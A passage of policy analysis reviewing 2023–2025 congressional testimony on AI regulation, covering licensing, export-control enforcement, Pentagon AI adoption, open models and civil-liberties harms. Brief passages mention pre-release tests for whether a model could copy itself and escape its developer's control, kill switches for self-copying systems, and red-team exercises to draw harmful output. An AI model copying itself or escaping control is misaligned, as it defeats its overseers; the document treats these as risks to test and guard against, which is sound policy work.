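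Murdick's proposals on liability relied less on government knowledge. Companies often release software without the thorough testing that food and drugs get, and their licence agreements commonly free them from responsibility for problems. In June, Murdick described a scale from releasing software this way to putting medicines through clinical trials. He wanted AI to move towards the clinical-trial end but did not say how far. In his closing remarks in September, he again raised software liability as a way for Congress to change companies' behaviour without responding to every problem itself.

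Making a company pay for the damage its product causes gives it a reason to test the product properly, and it knows the product better than any agency does. But after a pandemic, victims who sued might be unable to prove where the harm came from, and the company might not have enough money to pay them.

### A new agency in stages

Romney, a former businessman, said that if he were running a bank and worried about several new threats, he would first choose someone to take charge of them all, and that person would hire the experts. He asked the witnesses whether this meant a new agency or department.

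Murdick proposed nearly the reverse order, starting with information, auditors and existing powers and leaving a new agency for later. He agreed that a new agency might be necessary, and in both of his written statements he gave it the same jobs: checking how other agencies used and supervised AI, being the first to deal with new problems, and filling gaps between industry-specific regulators. In June, he linked the agency to the licensing of AI software.

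But Murdick also gave the House committee a list of questions to settle before creating a new agency. He asked which existing powers needed to be clarified or expanded, whether an existing agency could do the work, and how long a new one would take to set up. He also asked who would pay, whether licence fees might fund it, and how to prevent regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it supervises. Capture is a particular danger in AI because the companies employ so many of the people who understand the technology. An agency that relies on those people for advice may gradually adopt their view of what is safe.

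Murdick was more impatient in the September statement. He warned Congress that a new agency would take time and money to set up, and more time to gain political standing in Washington. He added that this was no reason to reject the idea, but it "shouldn't hold us up from taking other action now".

Drawing on his time in government, he told the senators that new organisations fail in two ways. If Congress gives them a very large sum at the start, officials struggle to spend it well under constant scrutiny from their overseers. If it gives them a little money and then forgets about them, they never grow. He suggested releasing the money in stages as the organisation reached clear milestones, though he admitted that he did not know exactly how to do this and that it was not his field. He closed by advising the senators to begin with simple systems that work, since "only in Greek mythology do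 complex systems spring into existence", according to the Senate committee's transcript.

Building the agency in stages would limit the damage from a bad start, but Congress would need some expertise of its own to tell whether the agency had reached each waypoint. The approach is also slow, so its wisdom depends on how soon dangerous models arrive. Murdick thought the most extreme systems were some way off, but Alstott believed that existing models could already help an attacker, and in his view an agency that grew by careful steps might have been too late.

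### Should fear of China prevent oversight?

Members of the House science committee hesitated for a different reason. They worried that China was close enough in AI that strict American rules might let it take the lead. Frank Lucas opened the June hearing with a Stanford ranking of universities by number of AI papers published, in which nine of the top ten were Chinese.

Murdick wrote that fear of Chinese advances should not deter the United States from overseeing AI. China "isn't 10 feet tall", he told the members. He objected to the ranking based on papers because papers are the easiest thing to count, and he wanted to include patents, investment, job advertisements and the supply of skilled people. He added that China had more than four times the population of the United States, so it would naturally produce more of many things. By most measures, he said, the United States and its allies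 together were stronger than China. In the record of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, he compares the rivalry to a wrestling match that would last for the foreseeable future. He says it makes no sense to panic whenever the opponent gets a hand on your shoulder.

He also argued that China and the United States wanted different things from AI. In his view, China's leaders cared most about mass surveillance and military command, and large language models were not a priority for them because a chatbot might mention the Tiananmen Square massacre or compare their president to Winnie the Pooh. China already restricted such systems more tightly than the United States did.

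This part of his argument is weaker now that Chinese companies have released large language models that compete with American ones, despite the Party's worries about censorship. His conclusion could still be right, because Chinese progress under strict content rules suggests that regulation and rapid development can go together. But content rules are not safety tests, and the Chinese case doesn't show how a long review before each release would affect an American company.

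Murdick's better answer to the members was that they should measure the effects of their policies. He described three competing aims: faster innovation at home, keeping key technology from rivals, and safety for users. Chip export controls serve the second aim but may leave American chipmakers less money for the first. Murdick asked whether anybody knew if the existing controls had slowed China down. He wrote that the government had no comprehensive way of finding out, and he pointed to a proposed Office of Global Competition Analysis as one possible remedy. Such an office could also help with safety rules. Some members feared that regulation would give China the lead, and measuring the effects would let them correct the rules if they turned out to be right.

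### The shortage of people

Murdick told the House committee that the importance of skilled people had been CSET's most consistent finding since it began its analysis in 2019. That year, by his figures, China produced 1.6 million graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and the United States 412,000. He proposed AI lessons in schools, more AI courses at community colleges, and federal hiring rules that gave applicants credit for AI certificates as well as degrees. He expected most of this to take years and immigration to be quicker, so he also asked Congress for an immigration programme for highly skilled workers. Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, cited a CSET report showing that two-thirds of graduate students in AI-related subjects came from abroad. Murdick replied that CSET's surveys showed people wanted to stay, and that much of what stopped them was bureaucratic.

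He wanted users to learn when to rely on an AI system and when to ignore it, much as soldiers who train together learn what to expect from each other. An official who trusts a system too much can do damage even if the system has passed every test. He did not think the government mainly needed people with doctorates.

Allen told Hassan's subcommittee that his former office, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, had authority for 100 military and civilian staff. But the armed forces filled posts there with people who might or might not know anything about AI, and no course existed to teach them quickly. A new AI regulator could easily end up in the same position, with all the posts it asked for but without the expertise.

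James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, asked who would own government data once an AI company had used it. The government holds large amounts of data that these companies want, such as scans of vehicles at ports. Murdick recalled a Homeland Security system whose contract didn't specify that the government owned the data in it, so the department had to pay every time it took any out. Allen thought the right arrangement varied from one project to the next. He said the government should guard some data closely and give some away, and he advised against fixing the choice in law. He wanted officials to have the training to make such decisions and the flexibility to use it.

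Lankford disliked that answer, saying that the idea of bureaucratic flexibility made the hair on the back of his neck stand up. His reaction points to a difficulty with building expertise first. Skilled officials are useful mainly because they can exercise judgment in cases that lawmakers did not foresee, and many members of Congress do not want officials to have that freedom. Better training would have prevented the bad contract that Murdick remembered, but Congress would still have had to decide how much it was willing to delegate.

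### Allen's case for rules on general systems

Allen began his testimony by saying that small groups could now do many things that had once required a government's money and staff, a trend that goes well beyond AI. He cited Islamic State, which flew more than 300 drone missions in one month during the battle of Mosul in 2016, about 100 of them to deliver explosives, with aircraft that typically cost $650. He said the same of biological weapons, for which the American programme of the Second World War had needed some 4,000 people, and of forged video, which an amateur could now make on a laptop.

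He used drones as an example of how a government can prepare for the wrong threat. The Department of Homeland Security had been buying defences that break the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Both armies in Ukraine had learned to break that link, and they were turning to drones that steered themselves without one. Many of the department's defences would not work against those drones.

Allen suggested that the law could require makers of software for forging video to leave a trace in every file that computers could detect but viewers could not see. For example, a real face reddens very slightly with each heartbeat, and the law might forbid software from imitating this. Romney pointed out that China, Russia or Iran would soon have their own software and would ignore the ban. Allen agreed, but said the rule was meant for amateurs, who can use such software but can't write it. Countering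 foreign intelligence services, he said, would take something more sophisticated. His approach looks for simple measures that make misuse harder, and accepts that determined states will get round them.

He made his main point about regulation at the end of the hearing, when he apologised to Romney for not having answered his questions. Until about 2020 or 2022, he said, most AI was "application specific". Developers trained a system on pictures of cats to recognise cats, or on satellite images to recognise military vehicles. Existing law handles such systems fairly well. A bank that uses AI to decide on loans must still obey anti-discrimination rules, and an aircraft with AI on board must still meet air-safety standards.

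ChatGPT is different because OpenAI trained it on something close to the entire internet. It will give advice on medicine, investments and nuclear submarine design, and no single regulator covers all three. In his written statement to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, Allen called sector-specific regulation "still useful and appropriate", but he also wanted general rules, mostly for the largest and most advanced models.

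Those rules would require licences for the most advanced models and know-your-customer checks by the cloud companies that support them. Allen gave them one sentence, which did not say who would issue the licences, which models would need them or what a company would have to prove. When he spoke to the senators, he said only that a new federal agency, or a new office inside an existing one, was worth considering. He had just hired staff to work out a detailed proposal and did not want to offer one before they had finished.

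He was more definite about the need to plan for much stronger systems. Moore's law is the observation that computers double in speed for the same price about every two years, which amounts to roughly a thousandfold increase over twenty years. He told the subcommittee that AI had advanced much faster than this over the previous decade, so rules written for the models of 2023 would soon be out of date. The thousandfold figure is right for computing power, but a computer that is a thousand times faster doesn't necessarily run an AI that is a thousand times more capable. His practical conclusion holds even if growth is much slower, because a regulator that can only deal with present models will always be behind.

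Allen therefore only partly fits the group that wanted to build government expertise first, but by far the most detailed request in his statement was for money and staff at an existing agency.

### Three hundred people to enforce export controls

That agency was the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces most export controls. Allen called the October 2022 controls on chips, chipmaking equipment and chip design software one of the two most important foreign-policy decisions of that year. But he told the senators that the whole bureau had only about 300 people and that its budget was heading for a cut after inflation, which he called "a grave error".

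For contrast, he described one Chinese memory-chip maker, Yangtze Memory Technologies. By 2021, 800 people there had reportedly been working full time for more than two years on replacements for American technology, so that export controls would not hurt the company.

The comparison is inexact because the 800 were trying to do without American products, whereas the bureau's enforcement staff look for people who buy them illegally. More investigators would not have stopped the company's engineers from inventing alternatives. But extra staff could help, as Allen mentioned, by working out in advance where a control would have the effect the government wanted. If a Chinese firm can replace a machine within two years, banning its sale to that firm may hurt the American manufacturer more than the buyer.

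His written statement offers better evidence, because it concerns the bureau's actual work. Current and former employees had told CSIS that the databases they used to track trade could do only a fraction of what they needed and regularly crashed. Analysts often relied on Google searches and Microsoft Excel. Investigators had found American and allied electronics in the wreckage of Russian weapons in Ukraine, some of it made years after the 2014 export controls.

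Allen explained that controls on chipmaking machines are easier to enforce than controls on chips. The machines are large, expensive and few, so the government can check each sale and to some extent see where the machine goes, whereas chips are small and sell in great numbers. He wrote that China's attempts to evade the controls were most flagrant for chips and too often succeeded.

Allen asked for another $44.6 million a year. About $25 million of it, for five years, would pay for modern software and analysts to use it. The software might show that a supposed tractor manufacturer in eastern Europe had the same telephone number as a supplier of engines to the Russian army. Better searches would produce more suspects, and the bureau's agents already had more companies to inspect than they could manage, so Allen included $18.4 million for 48 more enforcement positions and $1.2 million for secure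 offices for their classified work.

The 48 positions would have enlarged the bureau by about a sixth, a small increase for the task he described. The bureau's capacity also mattered for RAND's plans, because Alstott had named it as one agency that might be given the power to stop a dangerous model. If it had received that power, its employees would have had to judge the world's most advanced AI systems with computers that could barely track shipments of electronics. RAND's proposals for compulsory reporting and customer checks would also have sent some agency a large amount of information, which would have protected nobody without staff to read it.

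### The national-security forum of 6 December

At the ninth AI Insight Forum in December, senators heard from industry as well as think tanks. *Statements From The Ninth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from the Office of Senator Chuck Schumer, lists Allen, Anna Puglisi of CSET, and Michèle Flournoy and Jack Shanahan of CNAS among the participants. It also lists Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who attended as chair of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with technology and rivalry with China. Eight participants came from technology and defence companies, including Palantir, Anduril and Scale AI. Nobody came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, although Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, sent an executive.

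Schumer's office described the subject as AI and national security, including "maximizing AI development to bolster America's military capabilities". Allen and Shanahan stuck closely to that subject in their statements, writing mainly about why the Pentagon found it so hard to use AI.

Allen, in *Written Statement of Gregory C. Allen*, blamed the Pentagon's policies and procedures more than the technology, and made four recommendations:

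- **Shared infrastructure.** Each weapons programme normally builds and maintains its own computers. Congress finds this easy to track, but military headquarters end up with one-of-a-kind systems that struggle to exchange data. Allen wanted common software and computing for the whole department, or at least for each armed service, on the model of an Air Force system called Platform One.
- **Funded programmes.** AI projects often die after the development stage because nobody has a budget to keep them running. He wanted the Pentagon to choose a few important uses and make each a "program of record", an official programme with its own money. His example was Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap, expendable autonomous drones.
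- **Reform of requirements.** The Pentagon writes down what it needs long before a system exists, which assumes that officials can predict the technology. AI systems need testing, feedback and data from the units that use them, and the rules on staff posts and on the purposes for which each sum may be spent get in the way.
- **Careers.** The armed forces seldom promote people for their skill with data or software. The few experts whom the government does hire often waste their time fighting the bureaucracy.

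None of the four concerns the danger that a frontier model might pose to the public, yet eleven weeks earlier Allen had asked a different group of senators to license such models. He had not necessarily changed his mind, because the hosts had asked about military AI and held a separate forum on long-term risks the same day. His statement for the ninth forum is therefore poor evidence of how much he worried about frontier models.

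Most of Shanahan's twelve recommendations would speed up the adoption of AI. He wanted much more money for AI, modern data systems, closer work with commercial companies, and AI training for everybody from recruits to generals. He warned that adding AI to old weapons as a "sidecar" had worked badly, and he wanted the armed services to plan for AI while they were still designing a system. On the lesson of Ukraine, he wrote that an army needed both AI and Javelins, the anti-tank missiles Ukraine had used, and might put AI in the missile.

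Three of Shanahan's twelve recommendations deal with risk, and one of them is to take more of it. He thought the Pentagon was too cautious, and that its caution would make it irrelevant in a time of rapid change. He proposed fielding simple early versions of a system and improving them with their users. He also recommended "AI assurance", meaning testing and red teaming throughout a system's life. He considered this at least as important for AI as for any other military equipment, and he saw no conflict between testing and speed.

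Commanders would use these tests to learn whether a military system worked as intended. RAND wanted tests of privately developed models, to find out whether outsiders could misuse them. Both kinds of testing need some of the same skills, and Allen's proposals on careers might have produced people who could do either. But learning to buy and use AI for the armed forces gives an officer no authority over a company that is about to publish a dangerous model. The forum dealt mostly with the government as a customer, as Flournoy's recollection also suggests.

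Shanahan's last recommendation came closest to the other witnesses' fears. He warned that the United States and China each believed the other was rapidly building military AI, and might both rush untested systems into use. He wanted the two countries to hold official and unofficial talks that included defence staff who had worked on the technology. He also said the United States had not lost the race, because the Chinese army had much the same trouble adopting AI as the Pentagon did. Murdick had used a similar judgment about China to argue that there was room for oversight, but Shanahan concluded that the United States "cannot afford to slow down".

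Allen's experience suggests that such talks would be hard to arrange. He had told Hassan's subcommittee in September that while he was at the Pentagon, it asked the Chinese army several times to discuss how to keep military AI from starting a war by accident, and that the Chinese refused every request. He still thought international cooperation would be necessary, but he advised the senators to prefer measures that would also work if it failed.

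## AI company leaders: licences and safety standards, with dissent from open-source firms

Before Gregory Allen and Jeff Alstott asked senators for control over frontier models in September 2023, the heads of two companies that built such models had made similar requests. Sam Altman of OpenAI testified in May and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in July, both to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal, with Josh Hawley as its senior Republican. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, followed on 12 September. Among the companies that disagreed, IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI, while Meta and Hugging Face defended the open publication of models.

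### Altman's licensing agency

At the 16 May hearing, Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies ever coming before it to "plead with us to regulate them", according to the U.S. Senate's printed record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* quotes Blumenthal telling reporters afterwards that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs".

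In his opening statement, Altman said the government "might consider" licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capabilities. He was firmer when questioned by Lindsey Graham, who compared AI to nuclear power plants, which nobody may build without a licence. Altman agreed that AI tools should need a licence too, and that an agency should be able to take it away.

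Altman gave his fullest answer to Senator John Kennedy, who asked each witness what they would do as king or queen for a day. Altman wanted a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and to withdraw the licence from companies that broke safety standards. The standards would include tests that a model had to pass before release, such as whether it could copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. He also wanted experts independent of both the company and the agency to audit whether models met the standards.

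Much of this would have required companies to do what OpenAI said it already did, though an outside body's power to refuse permission would have been new. Altman told the senators that the company had spent more than six months testing GPT-4, its latest model, and had brought in outside red teams before releasing it.

Jon Ossoff asked which models the law should cover. Altman thought the easiest method was a compute threshold, which the government would have to adjust, for example by lowering it as developers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred a threshold based on what a model could do. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, he suggested the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or behaviour and the ability to help create new biological agents.

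Altman's examples fit badly with what he had told Mazie Hirono a few minutes earlier. She could not picture a licensing scheme for something so vast, and he answered that licences were meant for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most kinds of intellectual work, and not for what models could do at the time. But he had also told Hawley that the ability of "these models" to manipulate and persuade was among his greatest concerns. If persuasion was the threshold, GPT-4 might already have needed a licence. A capability threshold is also hard to apply to training, because nobody knows for certain what a model can do until it has been trained.

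Altman did not want a pause. When Hawley asked about the open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. He objected that nobody had said what should happen after the six months, much as Jason Matheny of RAND had done in April.

Altman was much vaguer about lawsuits. When Graham asked whether someone harmed by ChatGPT could sue OpenAI, Altman said the question was beyond his legal expertise, though he agreed that companies should bear clear responsibility. He did not claim protection under Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields websites from liability for users' posts.

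Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who testified alongside Altman, asked for a safety review before any very wide release, similar to the Food and Drug Administration's. He also asked for a monitoring agency that could recall products and for safety research funding.

### Amodei's tests before release

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) warned that within two or three years AI might let many more people carry out large biological attacks. He therefore wanted Congress to write rules for the systems of 2025 or 2026 rather than those of 2023.

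He estimated the pace of progress by multiplying three quantities: the number of chips used to train a model, the speed of each chip, and the efficiency of the algorithms. The number of chips was growing by a factor of two to five each year, speed was doubling every one to two years, and efficiency was doubling roughly every year. Together these figures imply growth of about 6 to 20 times a year, or about 30 to 400 times over two years. The range is wide, and the product is a better measure of what goes into a model than of what the model can do. Even at the low end, a slow legislature would be writing rules for systems that developers had already replaced.

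His first recommendation was to secure the "supply chain", from the machines that make chips to the finished models on companies' servers. He counted the theft or "uncontrolled release" of a model as a kind of export. He wrote that Anthropic and its competitors should have to meet strict cybersecurity standards.

The second was a "testing and auditing regime". Developers would test new models at regular checkpoints during training, to deal with dangerous abilities before they grew, and again before release. The tests would prioritise misuse in biology, cyberattacks and radiological weapons, but could also cover bias, privacy, child safety, copyright and a system's ability to escape control. Companies had just promised the White House to do some of this voluntarily. Amodei suggested that legislation could require the tests "for all models" and set standards that models had to pass before deployment.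 Speaking to the subcommittee, he added that the testers should include third parties and the government's own national-security experts, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

Under the proposal in Amodei's written statement, a company couldn't release a model until it passed a government standard. This is in effect a licence, although the statement does not use the word. Amodei also accepted the likely drawback more openly than Altman had. He wrote that strict standards might slow the development of AI considerably, because developers still found AI systems hard to control, and that this "may be a necessary outcome". He hoped that companies would instead compete to be the first to meet the standards.

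Amodei's third recommendation was to fund the science of measurement, because the tests would mean little without it. He thought it was hard to discover all of a model's bad behaviour without first releasing it widely, which the tests were supposed to prevent. He proposed that NIST oversee the process because its job was measurement. But NIST does not normally regulate companies, and Amodei did not explain which agency would stop a model that failed the tests.

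Amodei presented the three recommendations as parts of one argument. Controls on chips and protection against theft would preserve the American lead over China, the lead would give the government "breathing room" to impose strict rules at home, and better measurement would make those rules worth having. The argument depends on the lead lasting long enough, but neither Amodei nor RAND's witnesses estimated how much time the controls would provide.

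Amodei's testimony overlapped considerably with RAND's. He cited Matheny's testimony of 8 March as raising similar concerns about biology. Two months after Amodei testified, Alstott asked the Senate for tests at intervals during training and, like Amodei, said the science of testing was in its infancy. Amodei and RAND may have influenced each other, or both may have relied on the same small group of researchers. Either way, a later law requiring tests during training could not be credited to RAND based on its wording alone.

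Two academics testified with Amodei. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI at the University of Montreal, called for licences, much more safety research, and secure laboratories to develop defences against rogue AI systems. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, supported licensing and a national agency. He also wanted a compulsory "kill switch" for systems that broke into other computers or copied themselves, and recalls of systems that violated the rules.

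### Smith's licences for models and data centres

Smith had the most to say about infrastructure. *Governing AI*, a policy paper Microsoft published in May 2023, proposed separate licences for developers of highly capable models and for the data centres that ran them. Developers could deploy such models only in licensed data centres. On 12 September, Smith told Blumenthal's subcommittee that he supported licences for advanced models in high-risk situations and an independent agency to oversee them. He praised the legislative framework that Blumenthal and Hawley had just announced. He also wanted "safety brakes" on AI that controlled critical infrastructure such as the electricity grid, so that people could always take back control.

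Licensing data centres would give the government a second way to enforce its rules. A developer might hide a model's abilities, but a cloud company could refuse to run an unlicensed model. This would suit Microsoft, which owned one of the world's largest networks of data centres and could meet expensive security requirements more easily than a small hosting company. It would not restrict published models that people downloaded and ran on their own machines.

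### Rules for uses, and the case for open models

Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, disagreed with Altman at the same hearing. She asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules for specific uses of AI that become stricter as the danger to people grows. Companies using AI for risky purposes would have to assess the likely effects and test for bias, and people would have a right to know that they were dealing with a machine.

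Graham asked her whether Congress should create an agency. "I don't think so," she said, and he told her he could not understand how anyone could say that about such a transformative technology. On licences, she said only "some of them, potentially". She was partly concerned about speed, because existing regulators had said they could already act within their own fields and she did not want them to wait for a new body. Chris Coons objected that those regulators lacked money and legal powers, and she agreed. Towards the end of the hearing, Cory Booker asked whether Congress should also work on a suitable agency for the future, and she gave a qualified yes.

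Hirono doubted that regulators could sort general models by use, as IBM's approach required, because the same tool that writes a joke can help somebody commit election fraud. IBM sold mainly to businesses that used AI for known purposes, and rules on uses would have placed many of the duties on those customers.

Clement Delangue of Hugging Face had a different reason for wanting to regulate uses. A rule against publishing models would have hurt his company's business. He told the House science committee on 22 June that open research and openly shared models let small companies, universities and nonprofit groups build their own AI and inspect what large companies had built. He recommended documenting what a model was for and where it failed, and releasing some models in stages or only to approved users rather than publishing everything at once.

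Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, argued for releasing AI models openly before the Senate intelligence committee on 19 September. Meta had published Llama 2, a family of language models, two months earlier. LeCun expected AI models to become shared infrastructure, like the open software that runs the internet, and argued that openness let more people find and correct their faults. Meta also had commercial reasons. Free models could weaken competitors who charged for theirs, and Llama 2's terms barred companies with more than 700 million monthly users, including the largest of those competitors, from using it without Meta's permission.

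LeCun's comparison with software is convincing for ordinary faults. If an outside researcher finds that a model gives bad medical advice, the developer can publish a better version, and most users will want it. The comparison is much less convincing for deliberate misuse, because an attacker can keep the old version. The $800 experiment that Maggie Hassan described to other senators the same afternoon used Meta's own system. Bengio had already asked governments in July to stop companies from releasing more large pretrained models. He explained that training one might cost $100 million, whereas adapting a published one to a harmful task was very cheap.

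That low cost is also the best argument for open models. A small company that could never spend $100 million can adapt a published model to read medical scans or answer questions in a minority language. Governments can't easily keep this benefit while removing the danger Bengio described, since both come from releasing the model.

### Would licences protect the incumbents?

Altman was asking Congress to require a licence that his own company could afford but that would be a barrier to new ones. New companies can't spread the cost of lawyers, tests and audits over many customers, as a large company can. Licensing also risked regulatory capture, a danger Murdick raised in June.

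Senators and witnesses raised this objection at the May hearing. Marcus warned that regulation might be little more than show, yet impose a burden so heavy "that only the big players can do it". Blumenthal, who favoured licensing, worried about rules that let the "big guys" get bigger. Hawley said agencies were usually captured by the interests they were supposed to regulate. Kennedy asked whether anyone was qualified to administer Altman's rules, and Altman offered to send him recommendations. The offer was an ordinary courtesy, but a regulator staffed on the advice of a company it had to license would have been open to Hawley's objection.

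In reply, Altman told Peter Welch that "the regulatory pressure should be on us" and on Google and the few other leading companies. He did not want to slow down start-ups, independent researchers or open-source projects, and the threshold was supposed to keep them out of the licensing system. But he thought they would still need some rules, because a smaller model could also cause great harm.

A high threshold does answer the charge for most small companies. It helps less with a newcomer trying to catch up with OpenAI, which would need a licence just as it became a serious competitor. If training already costs $100 million, the paperwork may add little to the cost, but months of waiting for approval could be expensive. A high threshold also fails to protect start-ups that build on other companies' models. If the law stopped Meta from publishing its best model, a small company could lose its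 main supplier without ever having to apply for a licence. Amodei's suggestion of compulsory tests for all models would have burdened even smaller developers, unless Congress had scaled the tests to the developer's size.

When Booker asked Altman whether he was worried about concentration, Altman said there would be only a small number of leading developers and that this made them easier to watch, though consumers needed enough of them to have a choice. An agency can inspect five companies more thoroughly than five hundred, but that could lead a safety regulator to prefer a concentrated industry. Marcus, answering the same question, feared that a few companies would shape what people believe.

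In July, Hawley asked about the ownership of those companies. Microsoft reportedly held close to 49 per cent of OpenAI. Hawley told Amodei that Google had reportedly invested $300 million in Anthropic for a stake of at least 10 per cent, which Amodei said sounded "broadly correct". Amodei added that Google controlled no board seats and that the relationship was mainly about buying computing power. His answer addressed who made Anthropic's decisions, but it also showed that even a well-funded newcomer depended on one of the established companies for its chips.

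Hawley's alternative in May had been to "just let people sue you". A right to sue requires no licensing office that companies could capture, and start-ups don't need permission to begin. But it can still favour large companies, which can afford years of litigation, and it offers little protection against a catastrophe whose victims no company could afford to compensate.

The companies may have been sincere despite their commercial interest. Marcus, who had good reason to be suspicious, said that Altman's fears were plainly genuine to someone sitting next to him. But the design of a licensing agency matters more than the sincerity of those proposing it, because even an honest proposal can produce an agency captured by the industry it regulates. The critics of licensing also had commercial interests, since Meta and Hugging Face both stood to lose from limits on publishing models.

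### How the requests had changed by 2025

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 to testify before the Commerce Committee. Fortune (2025) reported that he now wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", and contrasted his testimony with the licensing agency he had proposed two years before. When Ted Cruz, the chairman, asked about a European-style system in which companies needed prior government approval, Altman said it would be "disastrous". In March, OpenAI had suggested to the White House that AI companies work with the federal government voluntarily and receive relief from state AI laws in return.

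Altman had already raised part of this in 2023, when he told Welch that an agency might slow American industry so much that China or someone else made faster progress. But he also said then that licences were meant for more capable systems than those available. By 2025 systems were much more capable, so by his earlier reasoning the case for licences should have become stronger.

The change also complicates the charge of protectionism. If OpenAI had wanted licences mainly to keep competitors out, it would have had more reason to want them in 2025, when it had many more competitors. It may have decided that the delays would hurt it more than its competitors, or simply that a Republican Congress and White House would not agree to a licensing agency. Altman's public statements don't make clear which of these was the reason.

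Anthropic kept asking for binding federal rules, but weaker ones. In 2023, Amodei had wanted models to pass a test before release. In June 2025, when Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws, he opposed the ban in the New York Times and proposed a national transparency standard. It would require developers of the most powerful models to publish how they tested for serious dangers and what they did about them. Outsiders could then compare a company's conduct with its promises, but a company could publish a poor policy and still release its model.

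Meta became more cautious about the openness LeCun had defended. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He described this as the company's choice and did not ask Congress to decide.

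## AI ethics and civil-liberties witnesses: outside scrutiny and protection from present harms

Altman and Amodei spent much of their testimony on what the next models might do. Another group of witnesses wanted Congress to start with the systems that employers, hospitals and government agencies already used, some of which had led to people losing their jobs, benefits or liberty. Three of these witnesses sat on panels with Jason Matheny of RAND, so members of Congress could ask both sides the same questions.

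### Forty thousand false accusations

Alexandra Reeve Givens runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit that defends civil liberties in the digital age. On 8 March she described MiDAS, a computer system that Michigan used to detect fraud in unemployment claims. Because of errors in its design, the state wrongly treated up to 40,000 people's claims as fraudulent. The state took money from their wages and bank accounts, and some of them went bankrupt. According to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, Michigan had recently paid the victims millions of dollars after years of lawsuits.

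Givens also mentioned hiring software that marked down women's résumés, and an automated interview tool that rated a reporter a 73 per cent match for a company even though the reporter had answered in German. The interview tool didn't work, which is a more basic problem than bias, and she wanted buyers to ask first whether a system did its job. She argued that faulty software can shut people out of an entire industry when many firms buy it, whereas one prejudiced manager can harm only the applicants to one firm.

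People often do not know that software has assessed them, and regulators may not know either. Givens therefore wanted a law along the lines of the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill that would make companies analyse and document their high-risk systems. She asked federal agencies to give specific guidance to businesses in their fields, including on when to refuse an AI tool. She also wanted the government to set an example as a buyer. Congress had already told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, to write rules for buying and using AI, and she wanted it to hurry. She left open how to divide responsibility when one company designs a tool and many others use it.

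Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, had helped write the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a set of non-binding principles. He told the same hearing why such faults are hard to find. Programmers write a procedure that derives a machine-learning system's rules from data, rather than writing the rules themselves, so they may not know why the system gives a particular answer or when it is wrong. For example, he said, software that reads tissue scans for cancer could miss a tumour or lead to harmful treatment for a healthy patient, and nobody would be able to tell.

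One company trained a hiring system on its own past decisions, which had favoured men. The system learned to identify and reject women even when their applications didn't mention their sex, using details such as attendance at Smith College, a women's college. Venkatasubramanian said that more data would not have solved the problem if the added data contained the same prejudice.

He asked Congress to protect people from any automated system that significantly affected their rights, opportunities or access to services. Developers would have to limit the system's use of personal data, explain it clearly, keep people in charge of it, and show that it worked and did not discriminate. They would document all this for independent scrutiny. Under the law, the Federal Trade Commission would supervise companies, and OMB and the National AI Initiative Office would supervise government agencies.

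When the chairman, Gary Peters, asked what this would look like inside an agency, Venkatasubramanian said the agency would consult the people affected, specify a single task and see test results before buying a system. After the purchase, its own experts would supervise the system and retest it regularly. This was more practical than anything Alstott could offer for frontier models, because the tests are easier. An auditor can check a sample of fraud accusations against the facts, but cannot easily establish whether a general model would help a stranger make a virus.

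### Chowdhury's case for outside testers

Rumman Chowdhury, who had directed work on machine-learning accountability at Twitter, testified to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology on 22 June alongside Matheny and CSET's Dewey Murdick. She said AI companies spent heavily on making their systems trustworthy, but she also wanted scrutiny from people whose organisations existed to inform and protect the public. Her first recommendation was to give independent researchers access to models. Europe's Digital Services Act, a law on large online platforms, already provided for similar access, and the British government had announced that OpenAI and Google DeepMind would open their models to it. Chowdhury was advising on audits under the European law.

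Access is of little use to researchers who fear a lawsuit. Chowdhury said that outsiders who find a flaw often tell the company first, and that companies often respond with legal threats. Her second recommendation was therefore to fund outside testing and protect testers legally. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, cited the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, as an obstacle. She had once proposed an exception for non-commercial users, but "large vested interests" had opposed it. She asked whether testers might instead register with the government as non-commercial. Chowdhury thought that would be a good start, provided someone checked that the testers were in fact non-commercial.

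Her best evidence came from Twitter, which had invited the public to look for bias in its model for cropping photographs. Outsiders discovered that adding a single dot to a picture could change the crop, and that the model tended to cut out people in camouflage. Her own team, many of whom had doctorates, had thought of neither problem. These faults were small, but they support her argument that a varied crowd will look for problems that specialists don't expect. With White House support, she was helping to organise a much larger exercise in which thousands of people, including hundreds of community-college students, would try to make leading companies' models produce harmful content.

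Her third recommendation was a central body without regulatory powers, which would do research, share good practice and help existing regulators. Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, on whose board she sat, was one model. Her fourth was that the United States take part in global oversight. Asked which problems needed it, she proposed looking for "the climate change of AI", meaning problems too big for any one country or company. Her examples included child sexual abuse material and radicalisation. In her December testimony to the House Oversight Committee, Chowdhury (2023) again asked for secure access to models and legal protection for testers, and urged Congress to support NIST.

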